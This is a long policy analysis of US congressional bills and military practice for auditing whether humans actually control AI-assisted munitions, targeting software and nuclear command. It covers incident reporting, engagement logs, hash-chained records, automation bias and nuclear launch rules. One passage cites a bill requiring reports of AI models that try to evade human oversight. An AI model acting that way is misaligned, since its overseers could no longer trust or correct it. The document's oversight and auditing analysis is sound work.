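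Most of the list is about security. The closest item to a missing human approval is "unauthorized autonomous action", one of several examples of concerning behaviour. If the hypothetical munition attacked in homing mode before the operator confirmed, that might count. If the operator confirmed in one second without looking, there would be no model misbehaviour to report. The same is probably true if a unit deliberately disabled the confirmation step.

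A supplier might not have to report even a munition that attacked by itself. The duty applies only to suppliers of models the secretary designates as "frontier", and the start-up's small ranking program probably wouldn't qualify. The bill's definition of concerning behaviour also excludes anything the supplier has already disclosed, so a supplier that once warned the Army about occasional attacks without confirmation could argue that it needn't report the next one.

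Each report must go to several officials, including the contracting officer, the chief AI office and Cyber Command. The list omits DOT&E, the inspector general and the under secretary for policy, who has to approve autonomous weapons. The secretary may add recipients, and it would be sensible to include these three when a report concerns a fault in a targeting system.

The bill has no specific penalty for late reports and no whistleblower clause. But the duty to report would be a contract term, so the department could use its ordinary contract remedies. Another section calls for procedures to escalate uncertainty, anomalous outputs and significant incidents for human review. The resulting records could cover operator errors that the supplier never hears about.

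### The Senate repository and the House programme

The House and Senate defense bills may capture more incidents. The Senate committee's text would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) quotes the committee describing the repository as "centralized". It is unconfirmed who would have to file reports and how quickly. Section 1634 of the committee's bill covers "insider threat reporting" for large AI contractors, which sounds like another security measure.

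DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) described an AI Incident Repository that the department was building for its own staff. It is unconfirmed whether the repository ever opened, but a committee could ask the department for it.

The House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 to 206. MeriTalk reports that it includes a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems from development through operation. An earlier subcommittee draft, described in the legal alert *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, would let department and contractor personnel report problems. The draft covers systems that cause or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, work outside "approved guardrails" or become materially worse at their task, as well as weaknesses that could lead to unauthorised behaviour. It is unconfirmed whether the House kept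 those definitions.

The table applies the available wording to the invented munition, on the generous assumption that Gillibrand's bill covers the supplier.

| Event | Gillibrand's bill | House draft | Senate repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault lets the munition attack before the operator confirms | Perhaps | Yes, if confirmation is an approved guardrail | Yes |
| An operator confirms in one second without looking | No | Probably not | Probably not |
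| A unit disables the confirmation step | Probably not | Perhaps | Unclear |
| The software ranks a bus first and the operator aborts in time | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, as a near miss |

The second row is the most worrying, because all three proposals are triggered by a problem with a system. Congress could add a reporting category for attacks in which the required human act was missing, late or impossible to establish from the log. Units would then have to report hurried approvals even when the munition hit the intended target.

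Requiring reports of every incident, including near misses, would produce more paperwork and perhaps less honesty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary, and whether reports go to regulators or other agencies, as important design decisions. In American aviation, NASA collects voluntary safety reports so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them. An operator who expects punishment for a hurried approval may well not report it. A reasonable compromise is to require reports of attacks made without approval and let people report near misses confidentially. Auditors could then use the near misses to find weak designs without assigning blame for each one.

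Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a civilian proposal, would give AI companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including models that try to evade human oversight, PYMNTS reports. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress. A model could try to evade oversight in a laboratory, so the Army might learn of the problem from such a report before anyone puts the model into a weapon.

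### Dates of discovery and notice

All these deadlines run from discovery, and a company has some freedom to decide when it discovered something. A case that came to light in 2026, which involved a consumer chatbot and no military system, shows why auditors need the discovery date as well as the notice date.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence. Employees considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for a report. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police within days of the shooting, about eight months after the ban.

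A high threshold is useful because reporting every alarming conversation would send police to the homes of many people who never meant any harm. OpenAI later said that it would have reported the account under its revised rules. The case shows why auditors should ask for the incidents that a company considered reporting but didn't. Gillibrand's bill would require reports to say when an incident occurred and when it was discovered, but a company that decides an incident isn't material would file no report.

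### Checking one disclosure against the other records

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented munition sends the Army this notice on June 22, 2026:

> On June 15 we discovered that software version 3.3 can, in rare cases, begin an attack in homing mode before the operator confirms. We are not aware of any operational effect.

The auditor can start with the agreement. If it requires a confirmation before every attack, version 3.3 doesn't comply, however "rare" is defined. The agreement should also show whether the Army had to approve the update and whether the company had a deadline for reporting faults.

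The review file shows that officials approved version 3.1 and that the company installed 3.3 on May 2. The auditor should check whether the fault appeared in tests of version 3.3. If nobody tested that version, that may be why the company discovered the fault late.

The company probably can't know whether the fault had an operational effect, because the Army has the engagement log. The munition destroyed the truck on May 19 while running version 3.3. If the munition was in search mode, this particular fault is irrelevant. If it was in homing mode, the auditor needs the times of selection, confirmation and attack, which the words "approved by operator" don't provide. Senator Kelly's proposed *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions detailed enough for a review after an engagement.

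Finally, the auditor should check the discovery date. Suppose the start-up's fault tracker has an entry from May 6 that reads "attack started before confirm, seen twice in simulation". A seven-day deadline counted from that entry would have expired on May 13, six days before the munition hit the truck. The manufacturer may reply that the start-up never passed the entry on, so the auditor should ask for the emails between the two firms. If the emails show that the manufacturer knew of the fault in May, and it certified version 3.3 as compliant on an invoice in early June, the late notice could become evidence in a False Claims Act case.

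## Checking from operational logs whether a person decided

Emails between the two firms can establish when they knew about the fault in version 3.3. To find out whether a person decided to attack the truck, the auditor needs the invented munition's engagement log, but that log is far too brief to settle the question. With a fuller log, the auditor could answer many questions but still wouldn't know what the operator was thinking. The auditor therefore also has to study patterns across many engagements and find out what operators do when the software is wrong.

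### What the log has to contain

| Entry | What the log should record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and basis | The target the software proposed, its score and the sensor data behind it | Whether the evidence pointed to a military target |
| Screen | The image and warnings on display, including any delay | Whether the operator could see the truck |
| Time | When the proposal appeared, when it would expire and when the operator acted | Whether there was time to look |
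| Act | Selection, confirmation, rejection, abort or no response, and who did it | What a person did |
| Authority | The order and limits in force, and the commander who set them | Whether that person was allowed to do it |
| Version | Hashes of the program, settings and model files | Whether officials had approved this software |
| Outcome | What the munition hit, and any later damage assessment | Whether the result matched the decision |

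Timestamps are the easiest log entries to misread. Suppose the ranking software puts a truck first at 14:02:11.0, the picture reaches the operator's screen 1.4 seconds later, and the operator clicks at 14:02:14.6. A log that measures review time from the ranking would show 3.6 seconds, but the operator had the picture for only 2.2 seconds.

An interval of 2.2 seconds is hardly enough time to find the truck and look for people near it. But it could be enough if the operator had already been following the truck on video for ten minutes, so the log should also show what was on the screen before the proposal. Long intervals are ambiguous too, because an operator who takes 40 seconds may be studying the picture or talking to someone.

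The basis for a proposal can be difficult to record. An AI model may give a truck a score of 0.91 without any reason that a person could check. Some programs can write an explanation, but it doesn't necessarily describe the calculation that produced the score. Storing the input images and the exact software version is safer, because a laboratory can then run the same case again. If the proposal relies on stored intelligence, the log should also include the date of that intelligence.

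Units have more reason to keep records of strikes than of proposals that operators rejected or let expire. An auditor needs both, because the approval rate in a file of only approved strikes is always 100 percent.

Search mode requires a different log, because the human decision comes at launch. The auditor needs to know what the operator and commander knew about the area at that moment, such as whether a road through it carried civilian traffic.

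An onboard recorder is destroyed when a munition explodes, so the invented munition would have to transmit its last images and scores before impact. If it attacked after losing the radio link, the control station might have no record of why it selected that truck. The Army could prohibit such attacks, or at least treat them as attacks whose basis can't be determined from the log.

### What the bills would require

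Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't list what an engagement log must contain. Three of the Senate proposals come closer to doing so.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's text would require records of "target selection data and logic", which describe the machine's part in the decision. U.S. Senator Kelly's bill, from which the committee took substantial portions, would also require records of "human operator actions". It is unconfirmed whether the committee kept those words. If it left them out, the Army could comply by recording why the software selected a target, without recording what the operator did.

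This would be an odd gap, because the committee's text would also ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Nobody could enforce that ban in a particular case without evidence of whether a person exercised that judgment. But Kelly's version requires the records only to the "maximum extent practicable", so a programme office could argue that a small, cheap munition can't support them.

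Schiff's HALO Act, also in the U.S. Senate, has the most detailed record-keeping duty of the three. Each covered weapon would need records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions, detailed enough for a later compliance review. The records would have to identify the commander accountable for the engagement. Before fielding, three senior officials would have to verify that the weapon provides "secure logging to enable traceability".

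The commander entry may be of little use to an auditor, though, because the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a four-star general hundreds of miles away, whose name would appear beside every strike. The bill also lets the department identify a commander for a "class of engagements". An auditor would still want the name of the officer who authorised the specific mission.

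Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate is less specific but covers more software, including the invented ranking program. Before a high-consequence use of AI goes into operation, an under secretary or higher-ranking official would have to ensure that it has logging and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". The bill does not list the entries the log must contain.

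| | Senate committee text | Gillibrand's bill | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's proposal and basis | Required | Not listed | Required |
| Operator's acts | Unconfirmed | Not listed | Required |
| Accountable person | Unconfirmed | Required, but not as a log entry | Required in the record |
| Image on the screen | Unconfirmed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Time available and used | Unconfirmed | Not listed | Not listed |
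| How long to keep records | Unconfirmed | No fixed period | No fixed period |

The phrase "sufficiently detailed" in the HALO Act might imply that logs must include the time and the screen image, since compliance is hard to review without them. But a programme office could disagree, and Congress could avoid the argument by naming both.

The bills also differ in what happens if a log is inadequate. Under the HALO Act, the department would have to stop using any weapon already in service that it couldn't attest was compliant. The same paragraph of the Act also calls for a justification of the weapon's "continued use", so the drafters seem not to have decided whether the stop is absolute. Under Gillibrand's bill, if Congress authorised the invented munition's search mode for three years, the secretary could ask for an extension only by certifying that the munition had operated within its approved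 limits. Without logs, the secretary would have to guess whether it had.

The House bill could supply some of the missing detail for the ranking software. Its markup calls for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover engagement recommendations and could include a standard log format.

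None of these proposals binds the Army yet. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that a July 14 vote to take up the Senate's defense bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. For now, an auditor can use the proposals as a checklist, but the only enforceable logging duties may be those in the munition's contract.

### Making a log hard to alter

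A complete log isn't much use if the unit can edit it after a bad strike. Hashes, the short codes that identify software files, can make such edits detectable. After each engagement, the control station computes a hash of the new record and combines it with the code from the previous engagement to produce a new code. If rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function and cₙ is the new code, then

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, H(rₙ)).

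Suppose the truck's record is number 212 of 300. If someone later changes "aborted" to "approved" in that record, the record's hash changes, so c₂₁₂ and every code after it change too. An auditor who has the original c₃₀₀ can recompute the chain from the records and see that the result doesn't match.

The auditor has to get the original code from somewhere the unit can't reach. Anyone who controls the station could rewrite record 212 and recompute the remaining codes in less than a second, and the new chain would be consistent. The station should regularly send its latest code to somebody outside the unit's chain of command, such as the inspector general. If it does this once an hour, a dishonest unit has at most an hour to rewrite a record without detection. During radio silence, the unit could have the whole mission to do so.

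The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a similar scheme for an international treaty in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A government would record what the operator saw and did in each engagement, seal and keep the record, and give the treaty organisation only its hash. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask the government to open the record of it, then check that record against the hash.

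With the chain above, the government could disclose record 212 and reveal only the hashes of the other 299. Each record should contain a long random number, because otherwise a foreign intelligence service could work out the contents of a short record by hashing every plausible combination of time, place and outcome until one matched.

A matching hash proves that the record hasn't changed since the station deposited the original hash, but not that the record was true. The clock may have been wrong, one soldier may have used another's login, or the software may have written "approved" when nobody pressed anything. An independent recorder on the button would be better evidence of whether someone pressed it.

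A hash also doesn't prove that every engagement is in the log, since a station can't hash what it never recorded. Serial numbers on the records and a count of the weapons help reveal omissions. If the unit received 40 munitions and 31 are still in their crates, the log and the training records should account for the other nine. A missing record for any of those nine would justify an investigation even if all the hashes match.

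### What an approval rate can't show

Suppose an auditor has a complete, unaltered log showing that operators approved 98 percent of 2,000 recommendations from the invented ranking software. The operators may have carefully checked the recommendations of a good system, or they may have approved almost everything without checking.

| | Careful review | Automatic assent |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
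| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong ones that operators rejected | 40 | 4 |
| Correct ones that operators rejected | 0 | 36 |
| Approved | 1,960 (98 percent) | 1,960 (98 percent) |
| Wrong ones that operators approved | 0 | 196 |

In the second case, operators reject 2 percent of recommendations regardless of whether the recommendations are right, perhaps because the video froze. The approval rate is the same in both columns because it depends on both the quality of the software and the quality of the review. A lower rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the review had improved, since the software might have become worse.

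Some patterns in the log can still be suspicious. Careful operators should usually take longer to review a street with fifteen vehicles than a desert road with one. If the median review time is 2.1 seconds in both places, they may not be looking at the surroundings. Simultaneous approvals from one login at two stations would be more suspicious.

The Army can measure how well operators review recommendations by planting errors, as in the pre-fielding trials with the school bus. Suppose it runs an exercise with the same software and adds 50 recommendations that it knows to be wrong. If the operators reject 10 of them, they have detected 20 percent of the errors. With only 50 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 34 percent, so even at the upper end, operators would miss about two-thirds of the errors.

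If the software made 40 mistakes in 2,000 real recommendations, operators with a 20 percent detection rate would approve 32 of them. Across the interval, the number approved would range from roughly 26 to 36. Using 200 wrong recommendations instead of 50 would narrow the interval to about 15 to 26 percent if the detection rate stayed the same.

The auditor should compare this figure with the rejection rate for correct recommendations. Operators who reject 20 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the correct ones are noticing some of the errors, though perhaps not enough. If they reject 20 percent of both, they can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

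It also matters which operators made the rejections. If five people saw ten errors each, one of them may have rejected all ten and the other four none. The total is still 20 percent, but the interval above is far too narrow because the trials aren't independent. The Army should also respond differently, because one good operator out of five suggests a problem with training or motivation, while similarly low scores for everybody suggest a bad interface or too little time.

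The HALO Act wouldn't require such an exercise. Under its testing section, tests "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations. But the act would require twice-yearly reports that assess how effective human oversight is in significant operations. The department probably couldn't make that assessment well without something like the 50 wrong recommendations.

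### From the exercise to combat

Operators may do better in an exercise than in combat because they are rested, nobody is shooting at them, and they may guess that the testers have planted errors. They could also do worse, because an operator who knows that no one will die may click through the list to finish sooner. The first effect is probably stronger in most units, but this is a judgment that the exercise can't test.

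The log can help show whether an exercise resembled combat. If operators looked at each proposal for a median of 12 seconds in the exercise and three seconds in combat, the exercise tested a different way of working. If the times, workload and use of zoom are similar, the detection rate from the exercise is more likely to apply in combat. The errors in the exercise also need to be realistic. Most people will notice a school bus at the top of a list of military trucks, but a civilian lorry of the same model as an army one is much harder to spot.

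Airport security offers a model for testing people during real work. Software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether the threat was genuine. The Army shouldn't copy this with armed munitions in flight, because if the software failed to cancel a planted target, the test could kill someone. It might be acceptable in a planning office where software proposes targets days before a strike and several independent steps can remove the planted ones, but somebody would have to be very sure that those steps work.

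A safer method is to randomly sample real recommendations after the event. Independent reviewers would look at what was on the screen at the time, without knowing what the operator chose or what the munition hit. If the reviewers would have rejected 30 of 200 recommendations that operators approved, something is wrong, even if most of the strikes happened to hit lawful targets.

### Evidence that people approve without checking

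Combat experience gives some support to the worry about automatic assent. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On March 23 a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, after the system classified the jet as a missile homing on radar. A British inquiry attributed the loss to classification criteria that were too broad, a probable failure of the aircraft's identification equipment, and training that hadn't prepared the Patriot crew to recognise false alarms.

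On April 2 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that the system displayed a false missile track and that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. A log of that engagement could accurately record a human act just before the launch, even though the people involved hadn't meant to launch anything.

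A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Army did this because a heavy missile attack leaves very little time for deliberation. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, but their crews relied on the software in the same way when many friendly aircraft were in the air.

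This history is why the exceptions in the bills matter. The HALO Act would waive its logging requirement for certain time-critical defences, but only if they are used solely against incoming munitions and death isn't a reasonably foreseeable consequence. After 2003, the Army would struggle to argue that a Patriot near friendly air traffic meets both conditions. The House's Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would exempt missile defence systems, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

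Experiments have also tested this tendency, called automation bias. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers more likely to rely on AI too much, although the participants were members of the public, not trained crews.

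Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) made the stakes feel higher in two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants briefly saw images of targets, classified each as an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed, people changed their minds in 58 percent of cases in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The images were hard to remember, which probably made people easier to sway than an operator with a live video feed would be.

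A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues is closer to the seeded-error exercise. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases to diagnose with help from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic score averaged about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the doctors who received sound advice. The doctors were working in their own field, were not in combat, and had far more than four seconds per case. The trial was small and medical, so the size of the effect may not apply to weapons, but it weakens the argument that training alone will fix the problem.

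Giving operators reasons for a recommendation won't necessarily stop them from trusting it when they shouldn't. Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies in 2025 and warned that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple. It is unconfirmed whether any study from 2026 has tested serving crews on their current targeting software.

### Gaza and Iran

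The best-known allegations of hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

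The Israeli military denied this account, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

A log showing 20 seconds of screen time wouldn't settle the dispute, because an officer might reasonably take 20 seconds to approve a target that an analyst had studied for two days. The officers alleged that this earlier work often didn't happen and that nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence. To check this, an auditor would need a random sample of approved targets and the notes analysts wrote on each one before approval, including their sources other than Lavender. No such sample is known to be public. If the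 error rate the officers reported is right, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list were there by mistake, and checking that they were male would catch few of those mistakes.

A July 2026 bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, which exempts missile defence, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI for five years, Axios reported. A log could show compliance with one more entry giving the second source, who consulted it and when. The definition of a non-AI source would need care, since a drone video may look like independent evidence even though software chose which clip the commander saw. The bill's general rule is much looser. It calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so oversight without approval would be enough.

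An American program that only listed potential targets could also fall outside the HALO Act's logging duty, which applies to weapon systems. The act exempts a system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets without a human operator's involvement.

Less is documented about targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. In March the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, using Anthropic's Claude, had suggested and prioritised targets during the opening strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that American forces were using AI tools to sort through data and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows how many proposals each person reviewed, how long the reviews took or how often anyone rejected one, and it is unconfirmed whether any public record does.

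News outlets also reported that month that a preliminary military inquiry had linked a deadly strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, to outdated target data. It is unconfirmed whether AI software played any part. Either way, an officer could study an old target file for an hour, make a real decision and still not learn that the building was now a school. To find the problem, an auditor would have to check the logs for the date of the intelligence as well as for evidence that the officer made a decision.

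### Objections to logging

Filling in forms would add to soldiers' workload and take the operator's attention off the video, so the system should record nearly everything automatically. Thirty seconds of compressed video at two megabits per second takes up 7.5 megabytes, so 2,000 recommendations would need about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Sending that much over a contested radio link is harder, but the control station can store the video and send only the hash. The operator might need to add a few spoken words about the authority for the attack, and in an emergency could do so afterwards, as long as the log records that they were added later.

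A more serious objection is that logs expose tactics. If an enemy captured a control station, the records could show how long operators hesitate, what the software misidentifies as a truck and where units tend to search. Encrypting the records and moving old ones off the station reduce this risk. Auditors can also work in a secure room instead of taking copies. Some risk remains because each additional person with access to the records could leak them. The military accepts a similar risk when it keeps mission orders and cockpit video, which it uses to improve its tactics and investigate mistakes.

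Commanders may also worry that investigators will use the logs to blame a 20-year-old for a click that took 2.2 seconds. That worry is reasonable, particularly if the software allowed only four seconds. But the entries that could incriminate an operator can also show that the operator never had a real chance to decide. A fair inquiry would look first at who set the time limit, who assigned twelve munitions to one person and who approved the interface.

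The hardest objection to answer is that operators will change their behavior to look good in the log. If the Army tells them that approvals under ten seconds look bad, they may wait ten seconds and then click. If the form requires a reason, many will type the same one every time. Auditors can make this less rewarding by not setting a target time for individuals and by relying more on whether operators catch errors they don't expect. An operator can wait ten seconds without looking at the picture, but has to look at it to notice that the vehicle at the top of the list is a bus.

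## Checking human control of nuclear weapons

An auditor can look for hurried approvals across thousands of munition attacks, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so evidence of human control over nuclear weapons has to come mostly from designs, procedures and exercises. The American rules on AI in nuclear command are short. The enacted one mainly protects human control over the last steps, when crews carry out an order, and does much less to protect it at the start, when software may help convince the president that an attack is under way.

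### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of satellites, radars, aircraft, radios, computers and people that carries warnings to the president and orders to the forces. Many details are secret, but the general sequence is well known.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Officers judge whether the signals show a real attack. If they think it is real, commanders join the president in a secure conference, describe the attack and go through responses that planners have prepared. The president decides, and nobody else has to agree.

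The president then proves his or her identity with a code, and a command centre sends the forces a short coded message. Crews compare the message with codes in their safes. For land-based missiles, two officers in a launch centre must turn their switches together, and a second launch centre normally has to do the same.

There may be little time for any of this. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in half that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

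| Step | What people do | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officers judge whether an attack is real | Telling launches from other heat sources; combining sensors into one confidence score |
| Advice | Commanders describe the attack and the options | Predicting targets and casualties; ranking responses |
| Decision | The president chooses | Through the information above or, in principle, through an automatic launch rule |
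| Order and authentication | Officers confirm the president's identity and send the order | Routing messages; detecting forged ones |
| Execution | Crews check the order and act together | Monitoring equipment, changing targets or replacing a crew's act |

How much AI the military already uses at each step is unconfirmed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help people decide faster but must never make the decision for them. That position would allow AI in the first two rows of the table.

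### What section 1638 protects

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA has two parts, the first of which is a nonbinding "sense of Congress". According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), Congress sees opportunities to use AI in securing communications and early-warning networks, in planning, and in modeling the nuclear stockpile by computer. It also urges care that AI doesn't make the most important strategic assets easier to compromise.

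The second part declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions three ways this might happen:

- through "the functionality of weapons systems", for example if an AI component could arm a warhead by mistake
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities", for example if software accepted a forged launch order
- through the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", for example if software replaced the crew

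The last two of the three items concern the order and what follows it. Warning and advice come before the decision, so the section doesn't expressly cover them. A lawyer could argue that the three items are only examples and that misleading the president also compromises a safeguard, but the wording gives that reading little support.

Summaries of the section often make it sound stronger than it is. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says that it keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control" and allows AI in early warning. But the section states a policy and sets up no means of ensuring it, and its only reference to early warning is about making the networks more secure. It neither permits nor forbids an AI program that interprets the warnings. Even AGORA's summary uses "requires" where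 Congress wrote "should", so it is safer to quote the text itself.

The section containing the policy statement doesn't require anyone to report on compliance. CustomsMobile, which reprints the US Code, shows the statement as a note under section 491 of title 10. Section 491 requires a report to Congress at least 60 days before a president implements a changed nuclear employment strategy. The report might cover a new strategy's reliance on AI, but the note doesn't require it to.

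Congress has written nuclear rules that are much easier to check. A 2017 law reprinted on the same page generally bars the defense secretary from buying systems for nuclear missions that rely on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The law has a start date and allows only one one-year waiver per case, with a certification to Congress. An auditor can check a parts list against it. A similar rule for AI could require the secretary to certify each year that no machine-learning component can start, approve or send a launch order.

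A January 2013 law also required the defense secretary to notify Congress's defense committees within 14 days of any "anomaly" in NC3, meaning any "unplanned, irregular, or abnormal event", whether a person or a system caused it. A false warning from an AI program would have fitted that definition. Congress removed the requirement from section 491 in December 2013, but may have moved it elsewhere. The first place to check is section 171a of title 10, which created the council that oversees NC3.

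### What the proposed bans would cover

The bans below were still proposals while Congress negotiated the fiscal 2027 NDAA, and they cover different actions. The Senate committee's text, which the Arms Control Association quotes, is about a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". In the U.S. Senate, the Coons-Reed bill covers only the decision to initiate a launch, and Gillibrand's bill covers selecting targets for a nuclear weapon and "the execution of launching or detonating" one. Slotkin's bill would prohibit using AI to execute a launch or detonation, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

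| Wording | Evidence of a breach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (law, policy statement) | A design in which AI replaces a required human act, though no official has a specific duty to prevent it | Warning and advice, at least expressly |
| Senate committee text (proposed) | Software that can order a launch or detonation without a person's choice | Warning, advice and targeting |
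| Coons-Reed bill (proposed) | The same, for a launch | Detonation, as well as warning, advice and targeting |
| Gillibrand's bill (proposed) | Planning files that show AI selecting a target, or an AI component that carries out a launch | Warning, advice and arguably the decision itself |
| Slotkin's bill (proposed) | An AI component that carries out a launch or detonation | Warning, advice, targeting and arguably the decision itself |

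A ban that uses the word "decision" covers different cases from one that uses "execution". Suppose a program decided when to launch, and crews turned their switches on its instructions. The committee's text would forbid this. Gillibrand's nuclear ban might not, because people would execute the launch, although another section of her bill says that AI may not replace accountable human judgment about the use of force. If instead the president decided and an AI component fired the missiles with no crew involved, Gillibrand's ban would apply, but the department could argue that the committee's text did not, because a human made the decision. A ban that used both words would be safer.

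Adding "detonation" covers bombs dropped from aircraft, which a lawyer could argue are not "launched". But it also creates a problem, because the Coons-Reed bill defines autonomy broadly enough to include anything that makes a system's action automatic. If the committee kept that definition, a very literal reader could say that an ordinary fuze, which sets off a warhead at a chosen height, makes a forbidden decision. The sensible reading is that the fuze carries out a decision people made earlier, and Congress could say so in the text.

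The broad definition is useful for systems that don't use machine learning. For example, a few simple rules could be enough for a system to fire missiles automatically if its sensors register nuclear explosions and it loses contact with Washington. The Coons-Reed bill would cover this system as autonomy. Gillibrand's nuclear ban mentions only AI, so its coverage would depend on whether such simple rules meet the legal definition of AI. An auditor who looked only for machine learning could miss an extremely dangerous system.

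Her ban on AI target selection would be the hardest to check. Nuclear planners choose most targets in peacetime, using many sources, so an auditor would have to trace how a particular target got into the plan. If a model picked the target from a list, that would probably be a breach. If it only found a missile launcher in a satellite image and a planner then chose to target the launcher, the case would be less clear.

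There's also a decent argument against this part of the ban, which is that software might notice that a target file is out of date or that a smaller weapon would kill fewer civilians. Section 1638 supports using AI in planning for roughly that purpose. Supporters of the ban can answer that a president in a hurry will choose among options that planners prepared long before, so a targeting error may not be reviewed again. Congress could allow AI to question a target but not to propose one.

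Gillibrand's bill contradicts itself too. It bans AI from selecting nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons, then lists the same uses among the "high-consequence" applications that a senior official may approve after tests and a legal review. The ban presumably prevails, since it would otherwise do very little. The definition of high-consequence applications also includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications". If that covers warning software, the bill would require written approval, logs and notice to Congress for it. None of the other proposals would clearly produce such records.

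The Coons-Reed prohibition applies "except as may be provided in another statute", so an auditor would also have to check for exceptions in later statutes. Both bills restrict only the Department of Defense or its secretary, so neither nuclear ban would apply if a White House aide asked a commercial chatbot whether an attack looked real.

### Presidential policy and the statement with China

Presidents have promised broader human control of nuclear weapons than Congress has. The Arms Control Association quotes the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" seems to include warning and advice, which the congressional bans do not cover.

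The Trump administration's May 2026 report on the Nonproliferation Treaty promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but it dropped the earlier phrase about all critical actions. An auditor using the older wording could list the critical actions and look for a person at each one, whereas one officer reading a computer's conclusion to the president might arguably satisfy the newer wording. The drafters may not have intended any change, but the 2026 text is the one to quote as current policy.

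An October 2024 White House framework on AI in national security also prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from those steps, which made it closer to an instruction than a general promise. The 2026 presidential memorandum on military AI may have replaced the framework, so an auditor would need to confirm that it is still in force before citing it as a rule.

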